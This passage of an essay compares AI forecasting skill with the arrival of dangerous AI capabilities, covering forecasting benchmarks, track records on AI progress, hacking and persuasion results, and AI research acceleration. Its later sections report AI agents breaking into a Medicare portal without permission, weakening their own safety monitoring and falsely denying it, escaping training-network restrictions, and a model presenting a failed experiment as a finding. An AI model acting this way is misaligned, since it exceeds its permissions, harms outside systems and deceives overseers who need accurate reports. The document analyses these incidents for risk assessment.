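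Alexander argues that the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in a game and in the real world, even though the real world is harder to forecast. The November test can't fully measure that gap, because its conditional questions come from a strategy game and its causal ones from an epidemic. A fair comparison would need all three kinds of question to be about the same setting.

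There is some evidence that errors carry over. In FreeCiv, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time, when the rate should have been at most 25%. In forecasts of historical American measles outbreaks 20 weeks ahead, the rate was 82%. This seems to conflict with an earlier paper by Merrill and colleagues, who studied the same measles records and found that the more capable models' high-end estimates were too high. Both findings can be true, because Lee and colleagues counted how often estimates were too low, while Merrill and colleagues took the size of the errors into account.

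Models' scores in the simulations correlated strongly with their scores on Metaculus' FutureEval leaderboard (0.90) and on a general index of AI capability (0.86), but much less with their scores on ForecastBench (0.37). After Lee and colleagues controlled for general capability, none of the correlations with real-world forecasting was clearly different from zero. Like ForecastBench's correlations, these results don't establish capability bundling, but they give no sign that causal skill arrives early.

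Other features of the test could make the scores too low or too high. The models saw only a report, while the true probabilities reflected everything in the saved state, so a perfect score may have been impossible. More reasoning might have helped a little, since five of seven models improved with it on a sample of FreeCiv questions, but all seven still did worse than answering 50% every time. The scores could be too high because the simulators are public and the models' training data probably included material about them.

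The effects of a policy are also harder to predict in the real world because people and governments adapt. Nobody in the simulated town avoids crowds, refuses the vaccine or travels elsewhere, and the rivals in FreeCiv follow fixed rules. A real government facing sanctions might find new trading partners, or attack sooner because it expects to grow weaker.

### Whether the probabilities fit together

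Advice usually depends on several forecasts, which have to be consistent with each other. Suppose a system puts the chance of war at 12% overall, 20% if the minister imposes sanctions and 15% if not. At least one of these forecasts is wrong, because the overall figure has to lie between the other two. The minister would conclude that sanctions add eight percentage points of risk if she compared 20% with the overall forecast, but only five if she compared it with the forecast for no sanctions.

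AI forecasters often make mistakes like this because they answer each question separately. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster rating a candidate as more likely to win by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%. The paper, also published in November, comes from Bridgewater's AI laboratory and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

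The method adds related questions to each original one, including its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of broader and narrower versions. GPT-5.1 searches the web and answers each question separately. A smaller model then reads all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and revises each forecast. Its training rewarded accuracy, penalised contradictions and discouraged large departures from the original answers.

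On 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026, the method reduced contradictions by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138.

| Method | Change in Brier score | What happened to contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | Fell by more than four-fifths |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | Fell by about half |
| Nearest set of consistent numbers | −2.8% | Disappeared |
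| Untrained model asked to reconcile them | +4.0% | Disappeared |

Removing contradictions between forecasts is easy, but it doesn't show which forecast was wrong. If a system gives 70% to an event and 50% to its opposite, one can subtract ten points from each to make them sum to 100%. But if the reasoning shows that the 50% rests on an outdated poll, only that number should change. Without access to the reasoning, the trained model improved the Brier score by only 2.7%.

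The method handles opposites, alternatives and nested events but not conditional probabilities, so it doesn't yet cover the sanctions example. It also works only on small groups of questions. A set of forecasts can still be wrong about causes even when its figures fit together perfectly, as they do in the election example.

### Options, questions and evidence

Probabilities are only part of advice. An adviser also has to think of options, notice when the client is asking the wrong question, and decide which evidence to trust. A minister who asks whether sanctions or talks would be better may need to hear about a third option, or learn that the troops on the border are there for an exercise.

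Epoch AI's tests of models on its own office work give some idea of how well they do these things. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes tasks such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but every piece of work would still have needed correction. The models did better on well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones that needed judgement.

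They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. GPT-6 Astra, for example, set the limit on answer length too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. An adviser that made the same mistake might report that a region was calm when its monitoring stations had lost power.

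The newer models still had this problem in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two score about the same on Epoch's general capability index, so a general score was a poor guide to this kind of work. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so it would be risky to let a model judge its own advice.

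Epoch's tasks are research jobs at one small organisation, and none involves advising a government. A larger test of professional work deliberately omits government. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe 206 tasks in eleven fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, and report that GPT-6.2 Astra came first. The fields include finance and law, which overlap with business advice, but also cybersecurity, biology and AI that improves itself. The test also includes research on making AI safe. If benchmarks give developers targets, as Forethought argues, this one encourages work on some of the most dangerous capabilities but not on advice to governments.

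### Why advice is hard to score and train

One inflation figure is enough to score a thousand forecasters, because they can all answer the same question and their forecasts don't change the figure. But only one adviser's plan gets carried out, and a good result may be luck. If decisions turn out well 50% of the time with one adviser and 55% with a better one, it would take about 800 decisions with each for the gap to reach twice its standard error. No government makes that many comparable decisions about war. Someone would also have to assign the advisers at random, because otherwise the better one might get the easier cases.

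To judge advice, people also have to agree on what counts as a good result. A forecast about casualties is right or wrong regardless of anyone's values, but a plan that saves lives at great expense may be good advice for one government and bad advice for another.

The usual substitute is to ask experts to grade the advice. Lee and colleagues mention InterveneBench, which checks models' reasoning about social interventions against expert-verified notes. This can catch obvious mistakes and missing options, but it measures agreement with experts, so an original plan that would have worked may score badly.

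This matters even more for training. Reinforcement learning on forecasts used thousands of resolved questions, which scored the model against outcomes it couldn't influence. A model trained on experts' grades learns to produce advice that experts like. If they prefer confident, well-written plans, it can raise its score by writing more confidently without giving better advice.

Randomised trials could partly test a model's causal forecasts. The model could forecast the results of trials in medicine, education or policing before they are published. Researchers could then score its estimates of real-world cause and effect, because a randomised trial measures the average difference between two groups. Governments don't run such trials of sanctions or AI regulation, so this wouldn't directly test the advice that matters most here.

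Simulations can give models unlimited practice with immediate scores, including on rare disasters and untried policies. Lee and colleagues suggest training models this way, but nobody has tested whether the skill would carry over to real forecasting. For lead time, S is therefore later for advice than for ordinary forecasts, and it can't yet be dated with any confidence. A ministry can use AI sooner if its own staff draw up the options and ask the system only what each would lead to. The system would still need to make good causal forecasts, but it wouldn't have to come up with everything a good adviser would.

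## How well people and AI systems have forecast AI progress

The forecasts that matter most for AI risk are about AI itself. A minister may want to know when a system will be able to break into a power grid, or whether rival governments would accept limits on AI. A forecaster that does well on elections and interest rates is little help if it does badly on these questions. AI is hard to forecast by the usual methods because there are few past cases to draw on and AI changes fast enough to make last year's evidence misleading.

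A forecast that puts a dangerous capability too late usually does more harm than one that puts it too early. Suppose a ministry needs 12 months to prepare for a hacking capability. A forecaster expects it in month 36, so the ministry plans to start in month 24. If the capability arrives in month 20, the ministry won't have started. If the forecast had instead been 16 months too early, the ministry would only have wasted some effort.

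Most forecasters have expected AI capabilities to arrive later than they did. Superforecasters have done worse than AI specialists, which is a bad sign for AI systems whose main forecasting achievement so far is matching superforecasters.

### Forecasts made before 2025

The oldest track record of AI forecasts is the best one. In 2016, AI experts predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares their predictions with what had happened by the time ChatGPT appeared and finds them "just right" overall.

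*Forecasting AI Overview* describes contests in which forecasters predicted how well language models would score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and MMLU, which has exam questions in many subjects. They underestimated the scores two years in a row, although forecasts on Metaculus were better in the second year.

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows the probability each group gave to results that AI later achieved.

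| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same people expected too much of green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about a thirtieth of what superforecasters expected and a sixtieth of what specialists expected.

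Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Taken individually, neither beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend formula.

The Institute also found almost no link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risks. This makes it harder to settle arguments about AI risk by asking whoever has the best short-range record, whether a person or an AI system. The two groups also disagreed about the long term. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the median date for advanced AI was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts.

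### The 18 months to October 2026

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and Todd thinks that anyone who had treated the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

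Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. The panel is unrelated to the forecasting system also called LEAP. It has more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and the table includes some of his forecasts.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
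|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
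| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

On both tests, Todd's forecasts were higher than most people's. He did better on task length, where he predicted 6 hours, and he may turn out to have been too optimistic about revenue. Like most forecasters, he also correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

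Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But overall progress has been 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. Some individuals predicted much faster progress than occurred. For example, Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false.

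Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, so this is a less systematic test than a tournament. Forecasters look better in a survey with questions fixed in advance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people, most with some AI experience, who predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about a test of machine-learning research, and slightly too optimistic about one of software repair. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later.

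The forecasters' worst benchmark miss was on a hacking test, where they predicted a top score of 62% and the best system reached 82%. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rating from medium to high, which it did. Many correctly argued that AI was unlikely to help experts invent a new kind of threat, but OpenAI's definition of "high" also covered giving real help to people with only basic training, which the forecasters misjudged.

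These misses matter more for lead time than the accurate forecasts do. The median forecaster judged AI's progress in mathematics and research well but underestimated it in hacking and biological weapons, two of the capabilities that determine D, the date when danger arrives. Two questions are too few to show a pattern, though Epoch AI also mentions a study in which superforecasters and biologists drastically underestimated how much AI could help with biology.

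### The Millennium Prize problems

The clearest recent surprise was in mathematics. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving seven famous problems, and until 2026 people had solved only one. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035, though that question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

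In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters still put the chance of AI solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year at 5%. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. By October, according to Todd, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems in mathematics.

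One miss at 5% proves little, since one in twenty events given that chance should happen. But most earlier forecasts were also too low. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. The closest forecast came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said early in 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one. His date was off by only a few months, although OpenAI solved one first.

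The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* shows how one superforecaster on the panel, Dan Mayland, used that statement. He was forecasting whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The problems were on average about a century old and only one had been solved, which suggested a low probability. The biggest influence on his forecast was how seriously he decided to take Hassabis. He gave a 40% probability by 2030, compared with about 20% for both the median expert and the median superforecaster.

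For 2027, however, he said 2%, and this had almost nothing to do with AI. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does, and the Institute waits at least two years after publication, so a solution from September 2026 can't qualify before late 2028. Mayland's 2% will therefore get an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0004, while someone who foresaw the breakthrough but overlooked the rule will get a very bad one. A government that read the 2% as a forecast of AI's mathematical ability would have been badly misled.

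### Predicting when AI would match top forecasters

People have also tried to predict when AI would become good at forecasting. In a 2025 podcast, the election forecaster Nate Silver said AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one to two. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues agreed with Cowen, based on a linear extrapolation of past ForecastBench scores. AI reached parity on that benchmark about nine months later.

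They also drew separate lines for the two kinds of question on the benchmark, and updated all three estimates in January.

| | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate in October 2025 | June 2026 | March 2026 | November 2026 |
| Estimate in January 2026 | June 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
| When AI reached the superforecasters' level | May 2026 | July 2026 | July 2026 |

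The January estimates for the two halves, dataset questions and market questions, were each about a month late. The overall estimate was later than both. This can happen because overall parity requires a single system that is good at both kinds of question, and a different system may lead on each.

The LEAP panel expected slower progress. In its fifth survey, from February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Superforecasters predicted most AI milestones too late, but they came closest on this one, which concerned their own field.

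The Institute's summary of the survey called superforecasters the "most bullish group" on automated forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the summary left out their reasons. Many of them expected an early AI win because of how the benchmark works, and didn't think such a win would mean much. They pointed to the age of the human score, the many questions about data-rich subjects such as weather and sport, and the number of entries, one of which might eventually win by luck.

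That is a fair complaint about the summary, but it doesn't make the forecasts more accurate. If superforecasters had already allowed for an easy benchmark and still forecast 2028, they underestimated either how easy it was or how fast AI was improving. One of them wrote that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard". Good Judgment pointed out that superforecasters were still almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI system on market questions, but by July an AI system ranked above them on those questions.

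The panel's question was about beating superforecasters, though, not matching them. In the latest scores in Harford's article, the best AI systems were still a tenth of a point behind. The 2028 forecast could therefore be right if AI systems stay level with the human score for another year or more without clearly passing it.

People were also slow to notice progress that had already happened. In early July, Astral Codex Ten used Metaculus scores to estimate that AI would match human forecasters in about six months. The Metaculus tournament's spring season had already ended without a significant human lead, but the results weren't out yet.

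### Why the forecasts were too low

Sempere (2023) suggests in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that people who do well on short-range questions pick up habits that fail on long-range ones, such as expecting things to change slowly. Suppose a pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any year. In each quiet year, a forecaster who says 2% adds 0.0004 to their total Brier score, where lower is better, and one who says 0% adds nothing. If the pandemic comes in year 50, the totals are 0.98 and 1.00, so the forecaster who said 2% has the better score only after trailing for 49 years. A tournament that rewards accuracy over a few quiet years will therefore tend to select people who expect nothing to happen. Training an AI system on a few years of resolved questions could teach it the same habit.

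This explanation fits the forecasters' errors on AI but not those on green technology, where they expected too much change. An analysis of a Metaculus tournament for Open Philanthropy found errors in both directions within AI, with forecasters underestimating benchmark scores but overestimating other signs of progress, such as computing power and the number of publications.

Todd explains his own errors more specifically. AI began improving faster in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody could be sure that this would last. He often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives a forecast of 10% after another 18 months, but if the score keeps doubling, it reaches 32%. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes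 by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved, which suggests that forecasters can fix at least part of the problem.

Forecasters get little practice on long-range questions, however, and Sempere points out that some of the most important ones, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, resolve only when it is too late. Forecasters' records also get worse when their warnings work, for example when they give a disaster a 40% chance and governments prevent it because of the forecast.

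Forecasters may also fail to consider what actually happens, and Bayes' rule can't help with a possibility that nobody has considered. Sempere's example is that observers in general didn't foresee the rise of large language models, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had long studied the dangers of AI.

Some experts, Alexander reports, don't think there is a problem at all. One reason to agree with them is that the misses are not independent. Epoch AI notes that scores on the benchmarks in its survey tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect the same general ability. One unexpected advance can then make forecasts of ten benchmarks wrong at once. If forecasting errors on n questions have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

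n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With ten questions and an assumed correlation of 0.7, that is 10/7.3, or about 1.4. The older misses overlap too, since the contests and the 2022 tournament both asked about MATH and MMLU. Much of the record could come down to two surprises, the rise of language models and the faster progress since 2024. Unbiased forecasters would be too slow both times about one time in four.

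This makes a long list of misses much weaker evidence of a lasting bias than it seems. But it shouldn't reassure a government much, because dangerous capabilities may depend on the same general ability as the benchmarks. If so, a forecaster who underestimates that ability will be late in predicting several dangers at once. Averaging many forecasts won't cancel the error.

### How AI systems forecast AI

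There is much less evidence about AI forecasters than about human ones. AI forecasters shared one failure with top humans, the 5% forecast for a Millennium problem. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which models predicted future scores on AI benchmarks. Their predictions for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, varied much more than those for the other tests, especially when the AI taking the exam could use tools. Predictions that far apart can't all be close to correct, so several must be badly wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show whether they were too high or too low.

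AI forecasters that can't search also know only about AI systems older than themselves, because a model's training data ends before its release. With a good scaffold, a model can find the latest benchmark scores and extend the trend, a method that did as well as the combined forecasts in the 2022 tournament. That should make AI forecasts of benchmarks nearly as good as those of well-informed people. It would help less with forecasting capabilities that have no regular test, or government decisions about AI.

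### Political questions about AI

In July, Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he had asked two AI forecasters how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty slowing AI down, with cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch's system estimated 1% and Preseen's estimated 2.2%. Alexander's own movement had put much of its money and energy into getting such a treaty. He didn't accept the forecasts because he thought the question was probably unlike those that AI forecasters are good at. He added that AI experts, including people worried about AI safety, had previously predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters. He admitted that it looked bad to reject the AI forecasters the first time they seriously challenged his views.

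His first reason is sound. No government has signed a treaty like this, and nobody has tested AI forecasters on a large set of such questions. His second reason is weaker, because the experts earned their record mainly on technical progress. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that the same people have done much worse on politics.

Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. It correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents, and that models would write notes to themselves as they reasoned. It also predicted a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological worlds, but neither happened as described. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo also worked on, has a similar record. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but it predicted that China would bring its AI companies under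 central control by mid-2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

Nardo thinks this matters more from now on, because politics will increasingly determine what happens with AI. Extrapolating from past progress can't show how the public will react to a serious AI accident, or whether tension over Taiwan will interrupt the supply of chips. Nardo also thinks forecasts have become vaguer, and takes this as a sign of the difficulty. In 2021, Kokotajlo spent a weekend writing one definite story about the next five years. *AI 2027* took a team months and looked only about two years ahead, yet it gave wide ranges of dates and two endings. That could equally mean that the team was more careful about stating its uncertainty.

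Most of Nardo's evidence comes from scenarios by one person and his colleagues, but the Epoch AI survey supports the same conclusion. Respondents' forecasts were close on most of the benchmarks, but they expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, about three times the true figure.

The argument applies mainly to AI specialists, whose advantage came from taking technical trends seriously. Superforecasters became known for forecasting geopolitics, and AI systems have matched them on questions that include a good deal of it. Their methods may work better than a specialist's for forecasting a treaty between two governments, since past arms-control talks provide some cases to count. Alexander therefore had less reason to reject the 1% and 2.2% than to reject a forecast of benchmark scores.

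Even if the 1% forecast is correct, it isn't enough reason for the movement to give up. The movement also needs to know how much its campaign would raise the chance of an effective treaty, and what else it could do with the money. Raising the chance from 1% to 3% might be well worth the money, while raising it to 1.01% might not. Estimating the campaign's effect requires a causal forecast, which nobody asked the AI forecasters to make.

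## When dangerous capabilities appeared, compared with forecasting skill

Whether dangerous AI capabilities arrived before forecasting skill depends on the danger. Some have already arrived, at least in an early form. AI companies took precautions against biological weapons more than a year before AI matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, and AI's hacking ability jumped three months before it did. But no AI system has shown that it can take and hold power, so forecasting skill arrived before that danger.

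Dangerous capabilities are harder to date than benchmark scores because a company may add safeguards before it knows whether a model needs them, keep its strongest model private, or report an accident months later.

### Precautions against biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stronger protections against misuse and theft, which its safety policy calls AI Safety Level 3. It made the announcement on 22 May (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 was the first model it released under these protections, and its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, hadn't needed them.

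OpenAI did something similar eight weeks later. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on 17 July, describes a model that can browse the web, run programs and carry out tasks for its user. Fortune (2025) reports that it was the first product OpenAI had rated "high" for biological risk. A model with that rating could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.

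Both companies were being cautious, and neither had shown its model was dangerous. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the new protections, which its policy requires unless the company has established that a model is far enough below the danger threshold. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that its agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

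So the 2025 dates mark when the companies could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities. If a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has crossed the threshold, adding safeguards is sensible, but by the same estimate there is an 80% chance that the model hasn't crossed it and that dating the danger from the announcement would be too early.

This also makes one of the forecasting failures in Epoch AI's survey less serious. Respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating to high. They were wrong about how cautious a company would be, which is weaker evidence that they misjudged the technology.

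The high rating has since become routine. In August 2026, OpenAI treated its updated GPT-5.6 models as high in both biology and cybersecurity while expanding access to ChatGPT for all users, including free ones. The danger such models pose now depends partly on how well their safeguards work.

### Claude Mythos Preview and hacking

The evidence on hacking is much stronger. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, explains that Anthropic limited access to a few major technology companies through a programme called Project Glasswing. The aim was to let them fix their software before attackers had anything similar.

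*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos completed the whole attack on one simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it.

Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos could do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished between two skills an attacker needs, finding a flaw in software and exploiting it. Exploiting a flaw means working out how to use it to crash a program or take control of the program.

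Mythos was clearly better at exploiting flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found Mythos about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Sceptics had seen little difference between the two models, partly because some tests used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos and because both models scored close to the maximum on others.

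It's less clear how much better Mythos is at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations may have found more simply because they searched more. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

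Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos's advantage over them is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. This matters because people have to check every report. Epoch AI expects that if such models became widely available, organisations would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

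If "dangerous" only means useful to attackers, dangerous capabilities appeared before April 2026. *5 Takes on Mythos* points out that the International AI Safety Report moved from largely hypothetical cyber risks in its 2025 edition to real incidents in its 2026 edition, including state-level attackers using AI for semi-autonomous attacks. IAPS describes sophisticated hacking skills in models throughout 2025 and a notable jump with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

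### Agents that acted without permission

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody had authorised it to do this, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators did not believe at that stage that it had reached personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

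OpenAI took nearly three months to disclose the breach. AI forecasters rely mostly on public information, so from June to September even an excellent one would have underestimated how far such incidents had already gone.

The breach was one of many cases of OpenAI's agents misbehaving. By 16 October the company had published 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Four days later it described two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). One company found and chose to publish these cases, so they are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave across the industry.

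In September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company stopped training and testing its most capable models in response. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (23 October) describes moving training and testing offline and using its strongest models to attack the new barriers. The models found several weaknesses, including new routes to the internet.

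These incidents show that agents can break into outside systems and get around a leading company's restrictions without anyone asking them to. June 2026 is a reasonable date for that threshold. The incidents didn't meet the higher threshold of autonomous action that people can't stop, because OpenAI stopped the training.

### Persuasion

For an AI system trying to influence a government, persuading people might be easier than breaking into their computers. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

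Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The donation result counts somewhat against that prediction, though many donors would say that giving money fit their interests, or at least their values. Getting an official to hand over a password or a parliament to pass a law is also much harder than getting a stranger to donate. June 2026 is therefore the date of expert-level persuasion in experiments, but the date of any large-scale harm from it is unknown.

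### The speed-up in AI research

AI that speeds up AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner. Two sets of measurements from November 2026, each with different weaknesses, suggest that AI research has sped up.

Pretraining is the first stage of training, and a model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) published the losses of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures, leaving out an internal model. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

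If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability the models gave to the correct next piece of text used to rise by about 2% a year. Since February it has been rising at a rate of about 17% a year.

The LessWrong user gw offers an explanation that doesn't require AI to be speeding up research. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released the benefits of two years of ordinary human research all at once in a model from about March 2026. If so, the steep line reflects a period of catching up and should flatten. gw calls this the explanation to beat, but doesn't claim that it's certainly true.

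Loss also measures only part of a model's capability. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Much of an agent's ability to act could improve without changing the loss.

The other measurement covers more of the process, but at only one company. A METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team found Anthropic's models improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

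The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the team had found most informative.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks the result implies a huge increase in what each researcher gets done. Her calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) goes roughly like this.

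1. Capability depends on both computing power and better methods. If capability grows twice as fast and computing power doesn't, methods must be improving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour grows, the speed-up in methods is the square root of the speed-up in labour. Labour must therefore be 4 to 9 times as productive.
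3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure today may be about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report about 12, which is consistent with this. But each step rests on an assumption, and people's estimates of their own productivity are weak evidence. In July, a piece in METR's *Notes* used how much code Anthropic's staff produce to argue for a figure above 2 from coding agents alone.

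Forecasters underestimated this development too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating without more computing power.

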